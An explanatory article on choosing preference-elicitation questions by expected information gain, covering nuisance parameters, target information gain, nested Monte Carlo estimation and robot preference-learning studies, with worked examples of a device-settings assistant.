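# Choosing questions about human preferences by expected information gain, and when the answers do harm

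## What does it mean for a machine to choose its next question about what someone wants?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person values by asking them questions, usually so that a computer program can recommend or decide something for them. The program can ask everyone the same questions in the same order, or it can choose each question based on the answers so far. To choose, it needs a way to compare questions before the person has answered them.

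The machine, called the learner from here on, usually chooses its next question by calculation. It holds a probability for each thing the person might want. For each question it could ask, it works out the possible answers, how probable each one is, and how each would change its probabilities. It asks the question that does best on average, updates its probabilities when the answer arrives, and repeats the process. Statisticians call this Bayesian experimental design, and machine-learning researchers often call it Bayesian active learning. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) points to successes in psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering, where the "question" is an experiment and the "answer" is a measurement. When the questions are about preferences, the answers come from a person, who may be tired or may click through a form without reading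 it. The learner has to assume something about how such behavior affects the answers, and a wrong assumption can leave it further from the truth than when it started, even if its calculations are correct.

Asking someone about every possible outcome can be impractical, as Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) show in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. Two prenatal tests can detect Down's syndrome early in pregnancy, but both raise the risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depends on how a particular woman weighs one prospect against the other. Even after they removed impossible and very rare combinations, their model had more than 70 outcomes for her to weigh. People find such questions hard, a fair number give inconsistent answers, and everyone gets tired. Clinicians had often assumed one set of values for all patients, which led to a blanket recommendation to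 test every woman over 35. A few well-chosen questions would at least let the advice differ from one woman to the next.

### Preferences as hidden quantities

The learner observes only a person's choices, so it treats a preference as a hidden quantity that makes some choices more probable than others. Economists and computer scientists usually express this quantity as a utility, a number for how much the person values an outcome. Here, θ (theta) stands for whatever the learner has to infer about these values. A query, x, is a question put to the person, usually a choice between options, and y is the answer.

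Before the first answer, the learner needs a prior, which assigns a probability p(θ) to each value θ might take. Chajewska and colleagues proposed estimating it from the databases of patients' utilities that medical centres already kept, so that the learner would first treat a new patient as typical of the population and then revise its estimate with each answer. Where no such records exist, the designer has to choose a prior, often one that gives every value equal probability.

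The learner also needs to know how probable each answer is for a person with given preferences. If people always chose the option they valued more, this would be trivial, but they make slips, and they waver when two options are close. The most common way to allow for this is the logistic choice model. If the person assigns utilities u(a) and u(b) to options a and b, then

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

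When the utilities are equal, the probability of choosing a is 0.5. A difference of 1 in favour of a gives 0.73, a difference of 2.2 gives 0.90, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference matters, because adding the same constant to every utility changes no choice probability. A large difference can mean that the person cares a great deal or just that they answer very consistently, and we cannot tell which from choices between the same two options.

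The formula is much older than the machines that now use it. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, traces its ancestry through psychology and economics, listing Thurstone's law of comparative judgment (1927), the model of Bradley and Terry (1952), Luce's choice axiom (1959) and McFadden's work on discrete choice (1974). Most systems that train language models on human comparisons also use the formula, under the name Bradley–Terry, in a "reward model" that learns a score for each text from people's choices between pairs of texts. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes it as the predominant approach, but adds that real data may violate it.

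One way to violate it is for something other than the preference to drive the answer. A hurried person may pick whatever stands first on the screen. Statisticians separate the target parameter θ, which the learner is after, from nuisance parameters, written ψ (psi), which affect the answers but are of no interest in themselves. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, give the example of a user whose stable preference is the target, while the accuracy with which the user takes in the options on a particular occasion is a nuisance. The learner cannot leave ψ out, because the probability of an answer depends on it. What it can do is average over it:

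p(y | x, θ) = Σ p(ψ | θ) p(y | x, θ, ψ), summed over the values of ψ

The vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the probability of the answer given the preference alone, and it is only as accurate as the learner's probabilities for ψ.

When an answer arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the learner's probabilities after taking the answer into account:

p(θ | y, x) = p(θ) p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x)

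Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible preference by the probability that someone with that preference would have answered this way. Dividing by p(y | x), the overall probability of the answer, makes the results add up to one. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next question.

### The settings example

Suppose an assistant program is configuring a new device and has to find out whether its user values privacy or convenience, denoted θ. It initially gives each a probability of 0.5. Users also differ in how they deal with forms, denoted ψ. Independently of what they value, a user is attentive with probability 0.9 and a default-taker with probability 0.1. An attentive user picks the option they value with probability 0.9, which corresponds to a utility difference of about 2.2 in the logistic model. A default-taker keeps a preselected option with probability 0.95,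 whatever they value, but answers like an attentive user if nothing is preselected. The numbers are invented, and the calculations are simple enough to check by hand.

The assistant shows a screen with "privacy" already ticked, and the user's answer is "privacy". Four kinds of user could have given it.

| Kind of user | Prior | Probability of answering "privacy" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
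| Values privacy, attentive | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.4050 | 0.743 |
| Values privacy, default-taker | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.087 |
| Values convenience, attentive | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.0450 | 0.083 |
| Values convenience, default-taker | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.087 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.5450 | 1.000 |

Each posterior is the product divided by 0.5450. The two rows for convenience add up to 0.17, so one answer has lowered the probability that the user values convenience from 0.50 to 0.17.

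Averaging over ψ first gives the same result. A user who values privacy answers "privacy" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905, and a user who values convenience does so with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.185. The answer is therefore 4.9 times as likely from someone who values privacy. If everyone were attentive, it would be nine times as likely, and the probability that the user values convenience would have dropped to 0.10. One default-taker in ten users thus reduces the strength of the evidence, as measured by this ratio, by nearly half.

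The table also shows that the probability that the user is a default-taker has risen from 0.10 to about 0.17, though the assistant did not set out to learn this. It rose because default-takers leave ticked boxes ticked (the match with the figure for convenience is a coincidence). Rainforth and colleagues advise carrying all the updated probabilities forward to the next question, including those for nuisance parameters. A learner that kept only the column for θ would lose the evidence about whether the user is a default-taker.

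### Measuring what an answer tells

To compare questions, the learner needs a number for how much it knows. Claude Shannon's entropy, from the theory of communication, supplies one by measuring uncertainty:

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) ln p(θ), summed over the values of θ

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so entropy is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Entropy is zero when one possibility has probability one, and highest when all possibilities are equally probable. The assistant's initial 50:50 probabilities have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. After the answer "privacy", the probabilities are 0.83 and 0.17 and the entropy is 0.455 nats, so the answer removed 0.238 nats of uncertainty about what the user values.

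A fall in entropy is a slightly awkward measure of what a single answer has taught, because entropy can go up. Imagine the assistant already had privacy at 0.9, and the user, with nothing preselected, now answered "convenience". The probabilities would go back to 50:50 and the entropy would more than double, from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. Yet the assistant has plainly learned something, namely that its earlier confidence was premature. The Kullback–Leibler divergence captures this better. It measures how far one set of probabilities, q, lies from another, p:

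D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(θ) ln( q(θ) / p(θ) ), summed over the values of θ

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping q and p generally changes the result. With the posterior as q and the prior as p, it measures how far an answer has moved the assistant's beliefs: 0.511 nats for the surprising "convenience", and 0.238 nats for the "privacy" in the table. The second figure equals the fall in entropy only because the assistant started from an even split. The divergence doesn't measure whether the beliefs moved towards the truth. A user who values convenience but leaves the default "privacy" ticked shifts them by the same 0.238 nats as a user who does value privacy.

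Both measures need an answer, and the learner has to choose before it has one. It can only average over the answers it expects. The averaged quantity is the mutual information between the preference and the answer:

I(θ; y) = Σ p(θ, y) ln( p(θ, y) / (p(θ) p(y)) ), summed over all pairs of θ and y

In this formula p(θ, y) is the probability that the person has preference θ and gives answer y to the question. If the answer is independent of the preference, p(θ, y) is p(θ) times p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. Mutual information equals both the average fall in entropy and the average divergence of the posterior from the prior. The fall in entropy and the divergence can differ for a single answer, as they did above, but the differences cancel when averaged over the answers the learner expects. The scores that rank questions, such as expected information gain, are mutual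 informations of this kind.

The quantity is symmetric, so it is also the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the preference:

I(θ; y) = H(y) − (average over θ of H(y | θ))

This form makes it easier to see what a good question looks like. If the learner asks someone to choose between two identical cups, its prediction is 50:50, the most uncertain it could be. Knowing all the person's tastes would not improve that prediction, so both terms are ln 2 and the expected information gain is zero. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the lecture slides that go with the Stanford textbook, describes the aim as finding a question where the model is uncertain but the human can give a clear answer.

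A question's expected information gain cannot exceed the entropy of its answer. For a question with two possible answers, that entropy is at most ln 2, so the question can yield no more than 0.693 nats on average. Identifying one of a thousand equally probable sets of preferences therefore takes at least ten such questions, even if the person makes no mistakes.

### From experiments to preferences

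This way of scoring a question dates to 1956, when the statistician Dennis Lindley applied Shannon's measure to the information an experiment provides, given what the experimenter already knew. Lindley had in mind experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". That restriction bothered some statisticians, who thought an experiment's worth should depend on what one does with the result. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, José-Miguel Bernardo justified the measure in terms of decisions in 1979. His argument treats reporting one's probabilities as a decision. If a forecaster is paid the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turns out to be true, the amount by which they expect an experiment to raise their pay is exactly Lindley's measure. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) presents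 the measure in the same way and notes how widely the field has adopted it.

Someone building a device or a medical advice system, though, usually wants knowledge of the user for some further purpose. Elicitation is the part where the learner asks questions, and the downstream task is the job the answers are meant to help with, such as configuring the device. A question can easily be informative without helping with the task. If the device has no network connection, and both privacy settings therefore produce the same configuration, the question about privacy yields as much information as before but doesn't help configure the device. Another chapter of the Stanford textbook, *Action*, describes this as the difference between reducing uncertainty and managing it.

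Chajewska and colleagues' program computes the best course of action for the patient on current probabilities, then picks the question whose answer should most improve that choice. A typical question is a standard gamble, which asks whether the patient would take a given outcome for certain or a lottery with a stated chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. The program updates its probabilities after each reply and stops once the expected loss from acting on imperfect knowledge of the patient's preferences falls below a set threshold. It takes replies at face value, so if a patient says she prefers the certain outcome to the lottery, it rules out every utility that would contradict her.

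Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, relaxed that assumption by giving each type of question a fixed probability of a mistaken yes and of a mistaken no, much as the settings example does for attentive users. He also gave each question a penalty for the effort of answering it. He mainly objected to looking only one question ahead. Suppose a recommendation would change only after two answers pointing the same way. A program that values each question by its own effect on the decision would assign both questions no value and stop asking. Boutilier instead planned the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for acting step by step when the true state is hidden. Here the hidden state is the person's utilities, and the available actions are to ask another question or to stop and decide. This makes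 the computation much harder, and he could only solve it approximately.

Scoring by information avoids this trap, since an answer can be informative without yet changing any decision. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, gave further reasons to prefer it. The designer may not know the eventual task, or may want a model that serves several, and working out how every possible answer would affect later decisions takes a lot of computation. They applied Lindley's measure to choices between pairs of items, using a model in which the person's utility can be almost any smooth function of an item's features. Such a function has infinitely many parameters, and a computer can't sensibly calculate their entropy. So they used the symmetric form of mutual information, which involves only the entropies of a yes-or-no answer. They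 named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement because it favours questions on which the hypotheses that are still plausible make confident but conflicting predictions.

Their paper also briefly discusses nuisance parameters, the unknowns that a learner isn't trying to learn about. They wrote that the learner can average these out of both terms of the formula and pick the question with the highest expected information gain about the other unknowns. Sloman and colleagues later called this score the expected target information gain, to distinguish it from the gain about all the unknowns together.

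## How is a question scored by the information it is expected to give?

Expected information gain (EIG) counts everything a learner expects to find out from an answer, whether or not it has any use for it. It is the mutual information between the answer y and both unknowns together, the preference θ and the nuisance parameter ψ:

EIG(x) = I(θ, ψ; y) = Σ p(θ, ψ, y) ln( p(θ, ψ, y) / (p(θ, ψ) p(y)) ), summed over all values of θ, ψ and y

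The question x affects every probability here except p(θ, ψ), but writing it each time would clutter the formulas.

Like the mutual information between a preference and an answer, EIG can be read in two ways. If we write p(θ, ψ, y) as p(y) times p(θ, ψ | y), then p(y) cancels inside the logarithm and leaves the expected fall in uncertainty:

EIG(x) = H(θ, ψ) − (average over y of H(θ, ψ | y))

If we write it as p(θ, ψ) times p(y | θ, ψ), then p(θ, ψ) cancels and leaves the version in terms of answers:

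EIG(x) = H(y) − (average over θ and ψ of H(y | θ, ψ))

The second is usually easier to compute, because most preference questions have very few possible answers.

### Counting only the preference

A learner that cares only about θ first averages ψ out of the answer probabilities, as the settings example did when it combined attentive users and default-takers into the figures 0.905 and 0.185. It then takes the mutual information between the answer and θ alone. This is the expected target information gain:

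ETIG(x) = I(θ; y) = H(y) − (average over θ of H(y | θ))

Subtracting ETIG from EIG gives the expected likelihood information gain. H(y) appears in both, so it drops out:

ELIG(x) = EIG(x) − ETIG(x) = (average over θ of H(y | θ)) − (average over θ and ψ of H(y | θ, ψ))

ELIG measures how much better a learner that already knew the preference could predict the answer if it also knew ψ. The name comes from the likelihood p(y | θ), the learner's estimate of how someone with a given preference would answer, which improves as the learner finds out about ψ. ELIG is an average of mutual informations, so it can't be negative, which means ETIG never exceeds EIG.

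Averaging over ψ gives a different score from assuming a value for it. If the assistant treated every user as attentive, it would expect to gain 0.368 nats about the preference from a screen with "privacy" already ticked. The correct figure is 0.293 if one user in ten is a default-taker. *Optimal experimental design* makes the general point that the average over possible answers must allow for uncertainty in both groups of unknowns, even if the learner wants to know about only one.

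Researchers have not settled on a name for ETIG. Feng and Marzouk (2019) call the approach "focused" in *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design*. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026) write "targeted" expected information gain in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*. Sloman, Bharti and Kaski (2023) used "transferable" instead of "target" in *The Fundamental Dilemma of Bayesian Active Meta-learning*, an early draft of their paper on nuisance parameters. They were considering a learner that faces one task after another, where θ stays the same and ψ changes with each task. The formula and the abbreviation are the same in the draft and the final paper.

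### Three questions compared

Suppose the assistant in the settings example can choose between three screens. The ticked screen asks about privacy and convenience with "privacy" preselected. The plain screen asks the same thing with nothing preselected. The third screen, the control question, preselects an option to deliver every notification twice, which is plainly worse for everyone and unrelated to privacy or convenience. Attentive users leave this option on by mistake with probability 0.05, and default-takers leave it on with probability 0.95.

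All the scores come from three entropies, given here in nats.

| Question | H(y) | Average H(y given θ) | Average H(y given θ and ψ) | EIG | ETIG | ELIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked screen | 0.689 | 0.396 | 0.312 | 0.377 | 0.293 | 0.084 |
| Plain screen | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Control question | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.199 | 0.206 | 0 | 0.206 |

For the ticked screen, the assistant expects the answer "privacy" with probability 0.545, which gives an entropy of 0.689. If the assistant knew the user's preference, the average entropy would be 0.396. It would fall to 0.312 if the assistant also knew whether the user was a default-taker. The scores are the differences between these entropies.

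The other reading gives the same ETIG. The answer "privacy" would remove 0.238 nats of uncertainty about the preference. The answer "convenience" would remove 0.359, because hardly any default-taker unticks a box and the assistant can take the answer more or less at face value. Weighting these amounts by the probabilities of the two answers, 0.545 and 0.455, gives 0.293 again.

A learner that maximises EIG would show the ticked screen, because 0.377 is slightly more than 0.368. A learner that maximises ETIG would show the plain screen, because it can expect to learn a quarter more about what the user values. The ticked screen has the higher EIG only because the user's answer also provides some information about whether they accept defaults. The assistant learns nothing about the preference from the control question, since people who value privacy and people who value convenience are equally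 likely to leave the silly option on, but the question is by far the best way to find out who accepts defaults.

The gap between the two scores can be much larger. Feng and Marzouk describe an experiment in which a setting d, between 0 and 1, divides a fixed effort between two measurements. One measurement is d times the target plus noise, and the other is (1 − d) times the nuisance parameter plus noise. Both unknowns have a standard normal prior. When the noise is small, EIG is highest at d = 0.5, which splits the effort evenly. ETIG is highest at d = 1, which puts all the effort into measuring the target. If the noise variance is 0.01, their formulas give 2.31 nats about the target at d = 1 but only 1.63 at d = 0.5.

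In that experiment the nuisance parameter does not affect the measurement of the target, so the learner can safely ignore it. Usually, though, the same answers depend on both. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for how much information about the target is lost as a result when language models supply the judgments. The formula uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine a parameter. With a single target and a single nuisance parameter, let A be the information about the target, D the information about the nuisance parameter, and C the amount by which the two overlap. If the learner has to estimate the nuisance parameter too, the information about the target falls from A to A − C²/D. For example, if A is 10, D is 5 and C is 4, it falls to 6.8. If C is zero, no information about the target is lost, however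 little the learner knows about the nuisance parameter.

### Asking, updating and asking again

The learner scores every candidate question using its current probabilities, asks the one with the highest score, updates the probability of every combination of θ and ψ, and repeats. It stops when it has reached its limit on questions or when no candidate scores high enough to be worth the person's time. Computer scientists call this procedure greedy because it always picks the best next question without planning the ones after it.

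A question's score depends on what the learner currently believes, so the learner has to recompute the scores after each answer. Suppose the assistant shows the plain screen and the user answers "privacy", which raises the probability that they value privacy to 0.9. The learner now has less left to learn, so the scores fall. A second plain screen, worded differently so that any slip would be independent of a slip on the first, has an ETIG of 0.146 nats, down from 0.368. The ticked screen's ETIG drops to 0.121 nats.

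An answer can also raise another question's score. The control question still has an ETIG of zero after the plain screen, because that answer gave no information about defaults. But if the assistant had shown the ticked screen and the user had left "privacy" ticked, the control question's ETIG would have risen from zero to 0.049. How much the tick reveals about privacy depends on whether this user accepts defaults, so a question about defaults would then give indirect information about privacy.

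Scoring every possible question can be slow. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, study questionnaires that show people a few products and ask which they would choose, in order to estimate each product's popularity among respondents as a group. If there are 20 products, and a question can show any two or more of them, there are over a million possible questions. Fukuda and Inoue sort the questions by the number of products shown, divide them into blocks, and score one representative from each block. The program then mostly searches the block whose representative scored highest, and occasionally searches the others. It won't always find the best question, but it doesn't have to score a million questions after each answer.

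They also multiply EIG by the estimated probability of a reply, because a long list of products may put people off answering. The program updates this estimate as people answer or fail to. A question with an EIG of 0.5 nats that 60% of people answer then scores 0.30, while one with an EIG of 0.4 nats that 90% answer scores 0.36. This accounts for missing answers, but it still counts a careless answer as a reply.

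### Estimating the scores

The settings example has four kinds of user and two possible answers, so the assistant can calculate the expected information gain exactly by summing over them. With continuous preferences, or a model with many parameters, the sums become integrals that can rarely be solved exactly. The standard method is then Monte Carlo estimation, in which the learner draws random values from its prior and averages over them.

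Sloman and colleagues needed this for a model of preferences in which the probability of a yes is 1 / (1 + exp(ψx − θ)). Here x is a number between −79 and 81 that the learner chooses, and θ and ψ have normal priors centred on zero. Their estimate of ETIG, written with averages, is:

ETIG(x) ≈ average over i of Σ p(y | θᵢ, ψᵢ) ln( Aᵢ(y) / B(y) ), summed over the answers y

To compute ETIG, the program draws N = 10,000 imaginary people from the prior, each with a preference θᵢ and a nuisance value ψᵢ. For each person, it keeps θᵢ fixed and draws M = 100 values of ψ. Aᵢ(y) is the average probability of answer y over those 100 values, which estimates how people with that preference would answer. B(y) is the average over all 10,000 people, which estimates how anyone would answer. (The paper prints sums instead of averages, which changes the scores but not their order.) The averages Aᵢ alone take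 a million evaluations of the model for each candidate question. ETIG is highest at x = 0, the counterpart of the plain screen, because the term ψx vanishes there and the nuisance parameter can't affect the answer.

This is a nested Monte Carlo estimate, because one average sits inside another with a logarithm in between. The logarithm biases the estimate. Suppose the true probability of an answer is 0.5, and a small sample gives 0.25 half the time and 0.75 half the time. These estimates average 0.5, but their logarithms average −0.84, while the logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69. Drawing more imaginary people in the outer average does not remove this bias, because the same kind of error occurs for each one.

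The ticked screen's true ETIG is 0.293 nats. If the assistant estimated Aᵢ from a single random draw of ψ and knew B exactly, its estimates would average 0.178, however many imaginary users it drew. With two draws of ψ they would average 0.247, with ten 0.282, and with a hundred they would be about a thousandth of a nat too low. The plain screen's estimate would be correct even with one draw, because ψ has no effect there. Too few draws of ψ therefore make questions that depend on ψ score too low, which can change which question scores highest.

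An error in B has the opposite effect, because B is in the denominator. Bartuska, Espath and Tempone (2025), in *Laplace-based strategies for Bayesian optimal experimental design with nuisance uncertainty*, treat the total bias as a difference between two terms, each inversely proportional to the number of inner draws used for it. The terms may partly cancel, and the estimate can be too high or too low. Bartuska and colleagues plan for the sum of the two terms rather than relying on the cancellation.

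Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, worked out how to divide the computation between N and M. For smooth functions, the mean squared error is roughly proportional to 1/N + 1/M², so M should grow with the square root of N. Sloman and colleagues used this rule to choose 100 draws for 10,000 people. If M stays fixed while N grows, the estimate converges to a wrong number. Even with the best division, making a nested estimate ten times as accurate takes a thousand times the computation, compared with a hundred times for an ordinary Monte Carlo average.

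Rainforth and colleagues found a way to estimate EIG with less computation when a question has only a few possible answers, as most preference questions do. The learner estimates the overall probability of each answer once, from all its draws, and reuses it throughout. This avoids recomputing one average inside another, so the error falls as fast as in ordinary Monte Carlo. For ETIG, the method removes only one of the two nested averages, because the learner must still average over ψ separately for each preference it considers. ETIG is therefore harder to compute than EIG, even though it ignores the nuisance parameter and EIG includes it.

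The Laplace approximation estimates that remaining average. For a given answer and preference, the program finds the value of ψ where the function inside the integral peaks, fits a bell curve there, and uses a formula for the area under the curve. Bartuska and colleagues build two estimators on this idea. One replaces both inner averages with bell curves, which is fast but leaves a bias that more random draws can't remove. The other uses the curves only to decide where to draw samples, then corrects for that choice. It takes more computation, but it approaches the right answer as the number of draws grows. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018) describes this second use of Laplace curves as a way to cut the number of inner draws substantially. It also reduces the risk that probabilities become too small for the computer to represent.

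A bell curve fits poorly when the possibilities form separate clumps, as is likely when people either read a form or don't, with few in between. Feng and Marzouk warn that Laplace approximations become unsuitable as the posterior departs from a normal distribution.

Neural networks need an even cruder approximation, because nobody can write down a useful posterior over all their weights. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) train several networks on the same human comparisons from different random starting points, and treat each network as one plausible account of what the person wants. They also try a single network with some units randomly switched off on each run. With either method, the program can score many pairs of behaviours in parallel and ask the person about the highest-scoring pair.

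They compare information gain with a simpler score, disagreement, which is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of networks that predict a given option will be chosen. The two can differ a great deal. If half the networks give the option a 51% chance and the other half 49%, disagreement is at its maximum, 0.25. But the networks' predictions are nearly identical, so the answer would give little evidence about which networks are right, and the information gain is only 0.0002 nats.

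### Looking more than one question ahead

Even an exact score covers only the next question. Boutilier called such strategies "myopically optimal". Scoring by information avoids the problem he described, where a program stops asking too soon, but ETIG has a different limitation.

Suppose the screen shows privacy and convenience side by side, and the assistant can't see which is on the left and considers both orders equally likely. It can ask whether the user chose left or right, and which side privacy was on. Neither answer alone gives any information about what the user values, so each question has an ETIG of zero. If the user reports the layout correctly, the two questions together have an ETIG of 0.368 nats, the same as the plain screen. A greedy learner that maximises ETIG would have no reason to ask either question, but one that maximises EIG would ask both, because EIG also counts information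 about the layout.

The obvious fix is to score whole sequences of questions, but there are too many of them. With 100 candidate questions, there are ten billion sequences of five, and even more options if later questions can depend on earlier answers.

Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu avoid the search by training a neural network in advance. In thousands of simulated experiments, the network chooses each step based on the results so far, and training adjusts it to raise the ETIG of the entire sequence. During the real experiment, the network only has to produce the next step. On an electric motor, producing a step took 24 microseconds, compared with 7.4 milliseconds for a method that recalculated everything each time.

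One of their simulations estimates how fast a patient absorbs a drug, with the rate at which the body clears it as a nuisance parameter. After a first dose, the network gives the next dose sooner if the drug is clearing quickly and later if it is clearing slowly. Training rewarded the network only for information about absorption, but it learned to respond to clearance because doing so makes later measurements more useful. The greedy learner with the two side-by-side options cannot do this.

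It is harder to tell from this work how much planning ahead helps. In a simulated bioreactor, the network's estimates had about 30% less error than those from the best fixed schedule. But a fixed schedule can't react to results, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of adapting, which a greedy learner would also have. The network also failed badly in 10 of 5,000 trials, when misleading early measurements led it to stop feeding the reactor, though the authors found that more training removes such failures. It learned from simulators built on known equations for motors, reactors and drugs. Training a network to interview people would require a simulator of how people answer, and the network's plans would be only as good as that simulator.

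## How well does choosing questions this way work?

Most tests of information gain use simulated people to answer the questions. A computer can simulate hundreds of users, and because the researchers set each user's preferences, they can check how accurately the learner estimated them. But the researchers also decide how the simulated users make mistakes. If those mistakes follow exactly the model of error that the learner uses, a good result shows that the calculation works. It is much weaker evidence that the method works for people who err in other ways.

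The baseline matters just as much. Any learner improves as answers come in, however it picks its questions. To measure how much the choice of questions helps, researchers have to give the same learner random questions and see how much worse it does. Many studies instead compare information gain with other baselines, such as an older scoring rule or a language model that chooses questions on its own.

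### Volume removal and easy questions

A person needs time to watch two robot movements, and their choice gives at most one bit of information, so robotics researchers had good reason to choose comparisons carefully. In their studies, the target θ is usually a set of weights for how much the person cares about features of a movement, such as speed or distance from obstacles. Volume removal was a popular way to score comparisons before these researchers turned to information gain.

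The volume an answer removes is one minus the sum of the products in Bayes' rule before the final division. In the first table of the settings example, the products for the answer "privacy" added up to 0.545, so that answer removed 0.455. The volume the learner expects a question to remove is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its answers.

This score depends only on how unpredictable the answer is. With two options, it reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever the prediction is 50:50, whatever the reason. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a comparison between identical movements always reaches the maximum, even though the robot learns nothing from the answer. The same happens in the settings example if the assistant can also show a screen that offers one setting twice under different names.

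| Question | Expected volume removed | ETIG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Same setting twice | 0.500 | 0 |
| Plain screen | 0.500 | 0.368 |
| Ticked screen | 0.496 | 0.293 |

Volume removal gives the useless screen the same score as the plain screen and a higher score than the ticked one.

Robots that used volume removal had nevertheless learned reasonably well. Bıyık and colleagues attributed this to the search algorithm, which tended to settle on questions that scored well but weren't the best. Even so, the questions could be very hard to answer. For example, a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate might consider every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. The question that splits the possibilities in half is whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, and hardly anyone could tell the two apart.

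Information gain avoids such questions because it favours those whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence. A comparison of identical movements scores zero, like the choice between two identical cups, and a comparison of 4.9 with 5.1 scores very little. The designer doesn't have to add a separate term for easiness, and the calculation takes about as long as the one for volume removal.

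Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving a car, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching past an obstacle with the arm of a Fetch robot. For each task they created 100 simulated users with random weights and had the learner choose from 500,000 random comparisons. They measured how closely the direction of the learner's estimated weights matched that of the true weights. The learner improved faster with information gain on all four tasks. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially among the first questions, but only slightly fewer than with random questions.

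These simulated users made choices according to the same logistic model that the learner assumed. The learner therefore had an exact model of how often a user would err on any comparison, which a robot working with real people would not have.

In some of the simulations, users could also answer "about equal". This reduced the number of wrong answers, and identical movements no longer had the highest volume-removal score, but the learner still learned faster when it chose questions by information gain. How often someone answers "about equal" depends on a nuisance parameter, the threshold below which they can't notice a difference. A sequel, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), gave each of 100 simulated users a different threshold and did not tell the learner what it was. To save computation, the learner chose questions by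 what they would reveal about the weights and the threshold together. Bıyık and colleagues expected this to reduce performance somewhat, since only the weights mattered. The learner still did better than one whose users had to choose a side every time.

The 2019 study also included people, fifteen in the driving and tossing simulations and twelve who watched a physical Fetch robot. Each answered 30 questions per task, 15 chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain, in a random order that hid which method had produced which question. After each question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the two movements apart.

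Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. They were also less likely to find the movements in these questions indistinguishable, though this difference was significant in the two simulations but not with the physical robot. At the end of each simulation, they saw one movement based on each method's estimate of their preferences. They preferred the one from information gain, and this result was also statistically significant. The researchers left the physical robot out of this test because planning its movements would have taken too long.

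This is good evidence that choosing questions by information gain produces better questions for people than volume removal does. It is weaker evidence that the method reduces the number of questions needed, because the participants didn't answer randomly chosen questions for comparison. Bıyık and colleagues also asked them to rank the features of the movements beforehand so that they would answer more consistently, and few people would do that before setting up a household robot.

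The 2020 paper reports this comparison again and adds a separate experiment on combining questions with demonstrations. Fifteen people trained a Fetch robot in two ways. In one, they demonstrated the task five times by steering the robot's arm. In the other, they demonstrated it once and answered 15 questions. They judged that the robot did the task better after the second method, and they would rather use that method again. They did not find it easier, and several complained that they had to wait about 45 seconds for each question. The robot chose these questions by volume removal, so the experiment supports asking questions but does not test choosing them by information gain.

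In simulations for the same paper, a learner that started with one demonstration and then asked 10 questions did as well as one that started with none and asked 20 to 35, depending on the task. Three demonstrations weren't always better than one. On the Fetch task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, the learner learned more slowly with three because they led it to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

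Easy questions may also have a drawback. Bıyık and colleagues mention later research suggesting that such questions can make people think the robot has not learned something that it has. For example, someone who has already made clear that the robot should keep away from the vase may be puzzled when it asks about something else and shows two movements that both pass close to it.

### When to stop asking

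Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's score, in the same units as the information, to determine when another question is no longer worth the person's time. The learner stops when no question has a positive score. The penalty can be the same for every question, or higher for questions that are difficult to interpret.

Suppose that answering each plain screen in the settings example takes effort equivalent to 0.1 nats. The first screen has an ETIG of 0.368 nats, so the assistant shows it. Whatever the answer, a second, differently worded screen has an ETIG of 0.146 nats, so the assistant shows that too. If the two answers agree, a third screen would have an ETIG of only 0.021 nats, so the assistant stops. If they disagree, the probabilities return to 50:50 and the assistant starts again. On average it shows 2.4 screens and identifies the right preference 98.8% of the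 time. An assistant that always showed three screens and went with the majority would be right 97.2% of the time. The rule uses fewer screens on average because it shows more than two only when the first two answers conflict.

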